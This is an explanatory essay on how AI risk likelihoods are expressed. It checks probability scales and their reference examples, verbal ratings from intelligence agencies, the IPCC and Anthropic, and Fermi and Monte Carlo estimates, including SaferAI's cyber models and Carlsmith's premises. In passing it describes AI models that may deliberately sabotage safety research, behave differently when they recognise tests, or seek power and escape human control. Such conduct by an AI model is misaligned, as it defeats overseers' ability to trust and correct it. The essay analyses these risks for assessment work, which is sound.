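Few people can intuitively judge a probability like 1 in 50,000, so PRA for AI gives two familiar events for each probability level. Assessors choose an initial level partly by comparing their scenario with these events. Elementary probability gives the exact likelihood of seven of the events, and four of those seven are listed at the wrong level.

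| Example | Level in the table | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a six with one die | LL-8 (1 in 10 to 1 in 1) | 1 in 6 | LL-8 |
| Seven heads in a row | LL-7 (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
| Two sixes with two dice, three times running | LL-6 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| A straight flush in a five-card poker hand | LL-5 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 1 in 72,193 | LL-4 |
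| Four of a kind in a five-card hand | LL-4 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 1 in 4,165 | LL-5 |
| A royal flush in a five-card hand | LL-3 (1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000) | 1 in 649,740 | LL-3 |
| Twenty heads in a row | LL-2 (1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million) | 1 in 1,048,576 | LL-2 |

The dice example is off by two levels. The probability of a double six is 1 in 36, so the probability of three is 1 in 36 × 36 × 36, or 1 in 46,656. The table also wrongly treats four of a kind as rarer than a straight flush. Of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, 624 contain four of a kind and only 36 are straight flushes other than royal flushes. A card player could find this mistake without arithmetic, because a straight flush beats four of a kind for being rarer.

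Several other examples depend on the player's skill. A basketball player who makes 80% of his free throws has a 4.4% chance of making 14 in a row, which matches the table's level of LL-7. At 90% the chance is 23%, which is LL-8, and at 70% it is 0.7%, which is LL-6. The table also lists a mediocre bowler's perfect game, which takes 12 strikes in a row, under LL-6. That would require a strike rate of at least 56%, which is too high for a mediocre bowler. A bowler who strikes one time in three has a 1 in 531,441 chance of a perfect game, which is three levels lower.

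Whether winning the lottery is an example of LL-1 depends on the game. Matching six numbers out of 59, as in the UK's Lotto, has a probability of 1 in 45 million, which is within LL-1. Winning a US Powerball jackpot requires matching five numbers out of 69 and one out of 26. Its probability is 1 in 292 million, which falls in the gap below LL-1.

These slips can change ratings. Two assessors might both believe that a certain AI-assisted attack has a probability of about 1 in 46,656 a year. The first multiplies her estimates for each step and looks up the result, which gives LL-4. The second compares the attack to rolling three double sixes in a row, finds that example in the table and writes LL-6. The second assessor's rating implies a risk more than 46 times as high as she believes, and it raises the final risk score by one or two points. Someone who compares a risk with four of a kind will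 instead rate it too low, so a reader can't correct the ratings by shifting them all in one direction.

Assessors can avoid the problem by relying only on the numeric limits, and correcting the examples would take an afternoon. PRA for AI's workbook has its own likelihood definitions and reference examples, so whoever corrects the paper should check those too.

The examples also mix exposure units. Some are per throw or per hand, some are per year, and albinism is a share of the population with no time span. An assessor working with a five-year time frame could easily compare her five-year risk with a one-year chance of being hit by lightning. Runs of coin tosses are duller examples, but they would avoid this problem and their probabilities can be calculated exactly. Runs of 2, 5, 8, 12, 15, 18, 22 and 25 heads have probabilities from 1 in 4 to about 1 in 34 million, and each falls near the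 middle of one level, from LL-8 down to LL-1.

Even correct examples can mislead assessors. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists among the project's weaknesses the danger that ready-made categories and examples anchor assessors' thinking and keep them from considering unusual scenarios.

### The UK National Risk Register

The UK government uses its scale for a different purpose, emergency planning. The current edition of its register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. According to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks and sorts them into five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) took the same ranges from an earlier edition for their experiments in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*.

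The three middle bands each span a factor of five. The scale separates 3% from 10%, and 10% from 40%, which is useful to someone deciding what to prepare for in the next few years. But it has almost no detail at the low end. Risks of 1 in 600 and 1 in 100 million both fall in the lowest band, whereas PRA for AI places them five levels apart. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 couldn't tell from a rating of "below 0.2%" whether a risk was within that limit.

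Each rating applies to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, up to half the population develops symptoms. The government puts the likelihood of that scenario, rather than of a pandemic of any size, at 5–25%.

The register's assessors rate accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. Each time span is sensible for its group, but the difference makes the bands hard to compare. At a constant annual rate, 5–25% over five years is about 1.0–5.6% a year, while 5–25% over two years is about 2.5–13.4% a year. A cyberattack at the same point in this band as a flood is therefore more than twice as likely in a given year.

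The scale does not rate AI itself. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses such risks by a separate method. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) identifies 26 of them. AI affects the register's bands only through other risks. Officials responsible for each risk must show how chronic risks make it worse, and the guide's example is AI automating cyberattacks and making them easier to launch. The band for a cyberattack may therefore include some contribution from AI, but a reader can't tell how much.

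When an MP asked whether the next register would include loss of control, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept a separate AI risk register that included such scenarios (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### A test for any scale

A reviewer can check most scales in about an hour:

1. Give two people the definition of the event and a few borderline cases. They should agree on nearly all of them.
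2. Find the exposure unit, the time span and the version of the AI system. If any of these is missing, the rating has no definite meaning.
3. Try to place 0, 1 in a billion, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1. Each should fit exactly one band or label.
4. Divide each band's upper limit by its lower limit, and compare the result with how far apart competent assessors usually are.
5. Calculate the probability of every reference example, and check that its unit matches the scale's.
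6. Pick one finished rating and read the reasons for it. They should make clear what new evidence would move the risk to another band.

If the scale's band boundaries or examples are wrong, its owners can correct the table and recheck the ratings near the errors, but if the event or the exposure unit is unclear, the assessors will have to redo their estimates.

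## Tying words such as "unlikely" to number ranges

Most people who receive a risk rating receive it as a word, such as "unlikely". An assessor can make a checkable claim with that word by assigning it a probability range beforehand. Intelligence analysts have been trying to do this since the 1950s.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls answering about 65%. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had worked on the draft and approved the wording with him, and their figures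 ran from 20% to 80%, so they had not agreed on whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would not notice them. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five ranges:

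- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 points
- probably not: 30%, give or take 10
- chances about even: 50%, give or take 10
- probable: 75%, give or take 12
- almost certain: 93%, give or take 6

Kent's scheme reserved "possible" for events that analysts could not put odds on, and ruled out modifying the word with terms such as "serious". The scheme had no phrase for a risk of 15%. Kent's chart also allows a chance of up to 12% for events "almost certain" not to happen, but just below it he explains the phrase as a chance of 5% or less.

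Kent's scheme failed mostly because colleagues did not want it. The critics he called "poets" accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the intended meaning. No one could stop an agency head from rewording a sentence at the final meeting, either. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, though he kept arguing for one. Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but not on "possible".

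### Three scales in use

US intelligence analysts must use one of two sets of terms from *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. British analysts use a yardstick that, according to the UK government, Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a third scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments.

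| US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
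| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

All three scales barely distinguish between rare events. The US scale starts at 1%, so it strictly has no term for an event that an analyst puts at 1 in 1,000. "Remote chance" on the UK yardstick covers both 1 in 25 and 1 in 25 million, and the IPCC has one term for everything below 1%. Many of the AI risks that assessors argue about may be below 1%. The scale in PRA for AI, by contrast, has six levels between 1% and 1 in 100 million.

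The UK's National Risk Register already has this problem. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials score malicious risks such as cyberattacks with the yardstick, then plot them on the same grid as accidents. But "remote chance" covers all three of the register's likelihood bands below 5%, so officials can't tell from the phrase alone which band an attack belongs in.

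The same word also means different things on different scales. "Remote" means 1–5% in US intelligence analysis, but at most 1 in 1,000 in the US military's safety standard and at most about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour for a large aircraft. Different units of exposure explain some of the gap, but a reader who applies one field's definition in another could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

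### Overlapping ranges

The IPCC's ranges are nested, so an outcome with a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. In ordinary speech, people take "unlikely" to mean that "very unlikely" doesn't apply, so many readers will assume a range of about 10–33%. But a scientist following the table may have meant only "below 33%", and may consider a probability of 2% quite plausible.

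Overlapping ranges are useful because they give a term to an author who is sure that a probability is below 33% but can't say how far below. Safety claims often take this form because regulators care more about the upper limit than the lower one. Still, "at most 33%" would be clearer than a term. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors with enough information give a numeric range, such as 90–95%, instead of a term.

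All three bodies separate likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. A 5% estimate can rest on thousands of cases or on one analyst's hunch. UK analysts add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, and ODNI forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high" and does not allow its authors to treat those ratings as probabilities. An AI developer that calls a risk "very low" is using the same words to describe likelihood.

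### How readers interpret the words

In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners with part of each disc coloured, and asked which spinner a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described better, and by how much. From the answers they drew a curve for each person and word, showing how well the word fitted each probability from 0 to 1. Each person's curves were stable but differed a lot from other people's. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't explain why readers disagree about a word, and asking them to think harder may not make them agree.

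Group averages are steadier. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, 1990) collected the numbers that people in 20 studies, mainly students, medical workers and science writers, had given for 52 expressions. The average for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study. "Possible" was the exception, as it had been for Wark, because some people use it for anything above zero and others for something improbable.

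Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "unlikely" means 16%, "very unlikely" means about 8%. By this rule, it would take eight "very"s to get from 16% to below 1 in 1,000. If the rule also holds for ratings of risk, readers will take a change from "very low" to "low" as roughly a doubling, while an assessor using tenfold bands would mean a much larger increase.

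Readers can misinterpret probability words even when they have access to the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Some participants could look up the IPCC's definitions, but their answers still differed from them. Answers were closer to the definitions when the researchers printed the numeric range beside the word in each sentence. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Printing the range reduced this error but did not eliminate it.

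The IPCC's numbers typically appear in a separate appendix, as Verma, Howgego and Padma noted in a news report on research into this confusion. The researchers urged the panel to give the percentage every time. People may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, according to evidence cited by Mastrandrea and colleagues. This is a particular worry when the outcome is a global catastrophe.

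### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes each kind of catastrophic risk from its systems in a few words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) considers the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rates this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic explained the phrase by saying that the models "do not pose a significant risk", which defines one verbal category with another.

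Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers four categories:

| Risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

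The executive summary gives no numeric range or time period for these words. Just below the ratings, Anthropic describes the risk in all four categories as "low". "Low" there includes "very low", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely".

Anthropic does quantify the harm it worries about, which is sabotage that would increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more in relative terms. Without a starting probability, a reader can't convert this into an absolute risk. A 50% increase could take the probability from 0.1% to 0.15% or from 10% to 15%, and the second change adds a hundred times as much risk as the first.

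It also describes situations in which particular words would apply. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight. These situations work somewhat like reference examples, because a critic can argue about which one is closer to how staff use the models now, but they don't show how far apart the two phrases are in probability.

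In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as still "very low", but higher than for earlier models. On any scale with wide categories, an estimate can rise without changing category. If "very low" had a published number range, readers would at least know the most the risk could have grown.

The August report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In its assessment of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cited "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reads the August argument as supporting "very low" for the pathways it analyses, with Anthropic choosing "low" out of caution. He agrees with the higher rating and notes that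 Anthropic rated one component, misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, as "low", so the total can't be lower than that.

Uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year if a safety argument is sound and 1 in 50 if it is not. An assessor who is 99% sure of the argument should put the overall risk at 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 1 in 3,300. If incidents reduce her confidence to 95%, the same sum gives about 1 in 900. The risk has nearly quadrupled and crossed into the next tenfold band only because she trusts the argument less. Anthropic may have changed its rating for this kind of reason, but a single word can't show how much of the change came from weaker confidence and how much from signs of danger. In February, Anthropic had stated the risk and the uncertainty separately for novel weapons, rating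 the risk "low" and adding that the uncertainty was substantial.

The event being rated also changed. In February, the category was sabotage, which included innocent mistakes by a model in a high-stakes situation. By August, it was misalignment in high-stakes settings, which excludes such mistakes, according to Mowshowitz. The August report also covered newer and more capable models. Other things being equal, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so comparing the two likelihood words may understate how much the risk of deliberate sabotage rose.

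The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic downgraded another rating, which it had given itself in February, after finding that an eleven-month lapse had undermined it. So outsiders can sometimes learn that the evidence behind a verbal rating was wrong, but not by what factor the rating was too low. The levels are also hard to keep track of. A security blogger's post on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that automated research and development "stays" at "low", although the February rating was "very low".

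### What METR agreed with

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these ratings. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, was "very low but not negligible". It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments, but was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

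METR's harsher finding was about the "very low" rating for automated research and development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish that rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR also reviewed planned changes to the section, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

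This scrutiny of the reasoning is useful, and it shows that a reviewer can accept a rating while rejecting the case for it. It is less clear whether METR and Anthropic agree about the size of the risk. One could have had 1 in 200 in mind and the other 1 in 50,000, much as Kent's colleagues thought they agreed when they had different odds in mind.

### "Cannot rule out"

According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. This wording describes what the model may be able to do and gives no likelihood of harm. Much like Kent's "possible", it fits a 1% chance and a 90% chance equally well.

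The phrase works better than "low" as a trigger for caution, because the developer has to act unless it can show that the capability is absent. But tests never reduce the chance of a missed capability to zero, so someone must decide how small a remaining chance counts as ruling it out. If one developer sets that limit at 1 in 20 and another at 1 in 1,000, the second developer's commitment is fifty times stricter, even though the wording is the same.

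### The case for leaving the numbers out

Developers have reasons to prefer words without numbers. The speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's pilot report, explained that safety cases in other fields rest on decades of frequency statistics, which AI safety lacks. An invented figure could suggest that such statistics exist. The UK government likewise has its analysts use words instead of percentages so that readers don't take judgements as more precise than they are. For poorly understood questions, the IPCC tells authors to describe the evidence and how much experts agree, without assigning a likelihood.

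Words also allow judgements that draw on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) aims to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". It says that the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a risk has passed a threshold, and that developers should instead make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

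These are good arguments against writing "0.03%", but they are much weaker against a range, which can be as wide as the evidence requires. The UK government publishes a numeric range for every term on its yardstick, which supports tying words to numbers. Anyone who calls a risk "very low" has already claimed to know that it is below some level. A developer that can't say whether the risk is nearer to 1 in 20 or 1 in a million has no grounds for calling it "very low", and should say that it doesn't know.

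The stronger objection to using words without numbers is that nobody can tell whether they were wrong, as with the power grid rated "low". One company's record is too short to test a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year either, but a number at least lets assessors check the more frequent events on which the estimate depends. ODNI requires clear statements of likelihood partly because an agency can't assess the accuracy of a judgement whose meaning is unclear.

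### Writing an anchored rating

The rule is to print the range beside the word every time the word appears, and to name the event and the period in the same sentence. Confidence goes in a separate sentence, with the reason for it and the evidence that would change the rating. With invented numbers, a developer might write:

> There is a very low chance (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) that one of our deployed models will deliberately sabotage our safety research during 2027 and that we will fail to find out within three months. We have moderate confidence in this range because the models may behave differently when they recognise a test. One confirmed attempt outside testing would raise the rating to at least low (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100).

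The ranges should not overlap, and each word should keep the same range from one report to the next. If the developer knows only an upper limit, it should give only that limit, such as "below 1 in 1,000". When a rating changes, the new report should give both the old and new ranges and say whether the change came from the evidence, the confidence or the definition of the event.

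## Making an order-of-magnitude estimate step by step

A developer that rates a risk as "very low", meaning "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000", has to estimate its probability. When there are few or no past cases to count, assessors often make a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They split the quantity into factors, estimate each one and multiply them. This helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. For example, there is no long record of AI-assisted cyberattacks that cost a billion dollars, but investigators have some idea of how many capable hacking groups exist and what they attack.

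### An invented cyber example

The numbers in this example are invented. The assessor first defines the event as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, in which attackers use a certain AI system and cause over $1 billion in damage. She estimates how many such events will happen per year, assuming that attackers can get around the system's safeguards.

Next she lists what has to happen and gives each factor a best estimate and a 90% range, meaning she is 90% sure the true value lies inside it. Each range here is one order of magnitude wide.

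| Factor | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capable groups, each making one attack a year | 10 | 3.2 to 32 |
| Share that choose a critical target | 0.1 | 0.032 to 0.32 |
| Chance that such an attack succeeds without AI | 0.01 | 0.0032 to 0.032 |
| Uplift (how many times likelier success is with the AI system) | 3 | 0.95 to 9.5 |
| Share of successes that cause over $1 billion in damage | 0.03 | 0.0095 to 0.095 |

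Her estimate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 3 × 0.03 = 0.0009 events a year, or about one every 1,100 years. She can check this in her head by adding the approximate exponents of ten. The sum is 1 − 1 − 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −3, which means about one event every 1,000 years.

Each factor must be conditional on the ones above it. The 0.01 is the chance of success for a group that has already chosen a critical target. This may differ a lot from the success rate of cyberattacks in general, because critical targets may have better defences and the groups that choose them may be more skilled.

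The first three factors describe attacks without AI, so the assessor can check them against history. Multiplying them gives her base rate of 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. If she found two such attacks in the past 20 years, her estimate would be about ten times too low, and she would need to find out which factor was wrong. Twenty years without a successful attack would be consistent with her estimate, but also, at 95% confidence, with a rate up to 15 times higher.

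Without the AI system, the rate of billion-dollar attacks would be 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003 a year. The system therefore adds 0.0006 a year, and the assessor should say whether she is reporting the total or the increase.

Her last step is to look for other routes to the same harm. The AI system might bring in attackers who could not have tried before. Suppose 100 less skilled groups now attack each year, 0.1 of them choose a critical target, 0.002 of those succeed with the system's help, and 0.03 of the successes cost over $1 billion. This route contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.002 × 0.03 = 0.0006 events a year. Because the routes are separate, she adds their rates, and the total rises from 0.0009 to 0.0015. An attack on an ordinary software supplier that spreads to a power company would be a third route. The calculations below use only the first route.

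### How uncertain is the product?

The product would be about 0.000003 if all five factors were at the bottom of their ranges and about 0.28 if all five were at the top. These extremes are five orders of magnitude apart, but they are very unlikely. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five are at or above the top of their ranges is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Usually some of the assessor's estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

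A common way to calculate this is to treat each factor as lognormal, which means that her uncertainty about its logarithm follows a bell curve. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, and for independent quantities the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances:

Var(log product) = Var(log factor 1) + Var(log factor 2) + … + Var(log factor n)

The 90% range of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so each factor has a standard deviation of 1 ÷ 3.29 = 0.304 orders of magnitude. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the product has a standard deviation of √5 × 0.304 = 0.68 orders, and its 90% range is 3.29 × 0.68 = 2.24 orders wide. That is a factor of about 13 on either side of 0.0009, or from roughly 0.00007 to 0.012.

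There is a shortcut. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the widths of the factors' ranges in orders of magnitude, then:

width of the product's range = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

Because the formula squares the widths, the widest range affects the result most. Widening one of the five ranges from one order to two would widen the result from 2.2 orders to 2.8. Halving that range instead would narrow the result only from 2.2 orders to 2.1. Assessors should therefore usually spend their research time on the factor they know least about.

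### Median and mean

In this example 0.0009 is the median: the assessor thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below it. The mean is higher, as it was for the power grid estimate. For a lognormal quantity:

mean ÷ median = e^(s²/2)

Here s is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, 0.68 × 2.303 = 1.565. The ratio is e^1.22, or 3.4, so the mean is about 0.0031 events a year, or one every 330 years. The median and the mean fall on opposite sides of 1 in 1,000, so the assessor must say which one she is using before she chooses a band.

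The mean also depends heavily on the widths of the ranges, which are often guesses themselves. If each factor's range were one and a half orders of magnitude wide instead of one, the median would stay at 0.0009, but the mean would be about 16 times the median.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that experts asked for a "best estimate" tend to give the mode, the single value they consider most likely. The mode of a lognormal quantity is lower than its median. If the five best estimates in the table were modes, and the ranges were just as wide, the median of the product would be about 0.01, nearly 12 times higher than if they were medians. An assessor can avoid mistaking modes for medians by asking for a value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below.

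### What single numbers hide: the Fermi paradox

Fermi also gave his name to a puzzle about extraterrestrial life. Our galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply many civilisations, yet astronomers have found none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that much of the puzzle comes from multiplying single-number estimates.

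Sandberg and colleagues give a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, and repeated this many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of cases.

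The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But using single numbers gives a misleading picture of the chance of an empty galaxy. A few low factors are enough to make life extremely rare, and the astronomer who uses 0.1 for every factor unintentionally rules that out.

With ranges based on current science, the gap between mean and median is far larger. Sandberg and colleagues get a mean of 27 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. Both figures come from the same distribution, yet a reader who saw only the mean would get a very different impression from one who saw only the median.

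In AI risk, the worry is usually that the true risk is higher than the estimate. With the ranges included, the cyber example gives about a 6% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 100 a year, which the single figure of 0.0009 seems to rule out.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, a research organisation, has made one of the first attempts to apply this kind of procedure systematically to AI misuse. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

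1. Choose scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and attack methods give 560 possible combinations, and SaferAI modelled nine scenarios in detail.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from each success. The chance of success splits further into steps such as getting into a network and moving through it.
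3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using incident records and base rates.
4. Choose measurements that indicate what an AI system can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
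6. Turn the answers into probability distributions and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times.

The simulation does the same job as the square-root formula, but it also works for factors that aren't lognormal.

Murray and colleagues stop splitting a factor when an expert can estimate it directly, or when data exist on the overall outcome but not on the steps behind it. They omit steps that an attack could succeed without. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, they sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, including three they had altered and supported with false reasons, and he objected to all three.

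One of the nine models covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, 10 such groups would each make 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected $102 million in damage a year.

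They then checked whether this was plausible. Their figures imply that each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If an estimated 3,000 people in the same business bring in that much each, ransoms total about $600 million a year worldwide. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This supports the number of successful attacks and the size of the ransoms taken together, but provides little evidence about the cost of recovery, which makes up most of the damage.

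For attackers with the best AI of late 2025, the simulation gave these results:

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 1.2 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 0.9 |
| Chance of success | 0.44% | 1.6% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.8 million | 0.8 |
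| Total damage per year, including ransoms | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion | 2.3 |

The square-root formula predicts this total well. The widths of the four factors combine to √(1.2² + 0.9² + 1.5² + 0.8²), or 2.3 orders of magnitude. For a future AI system that can solve all the benchmark tasks, the range for total damage rises to between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

These ranges are probably too narrow, because the estimates behind them came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. Nine human experts who estimated the same scenario were less certain and expected AI to increase the damage much more, in places by over ten times as much. SaferAI used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, because the process takes each expert up to a month of part-time work.

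In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. It was lower in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues say this is because the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would get in the attackers' way, and because they often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI did. The narrower ranges lowered the mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

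### Carlsmith's six premises

There are no past incidents of the right kind to supply a base rate for the risk that AI systems escape human control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, instead multiplies his degrees of belief in six premises. The report is about AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works in the real world.

Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) lists 12 reviewers of the argument and 21 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who later gave their own probabilities. The superforecasters' medians from May 2023 appear beside Carlsmith's original figures.

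| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
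| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | About 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' overall estimate was a fifth of Carlsmith's, even though they gave higher probabilities for the first three premises. Comparing the estimates premise by premise shows that they differ most on the fifth, by a factor of eight. Someone who wanted to resolve the dispute should therefore ask why the superforecasters expected people to contain a trillion-dollar failure.

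Multiplying the superforecasters' published medians for each premise gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake. The median for each premise can come from a different person, and multiplying the medians generally doesn't give the same result as multiplying each person's estimates and then taking the median.

Carlsmith describes his figures as unstable. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to above 10%.

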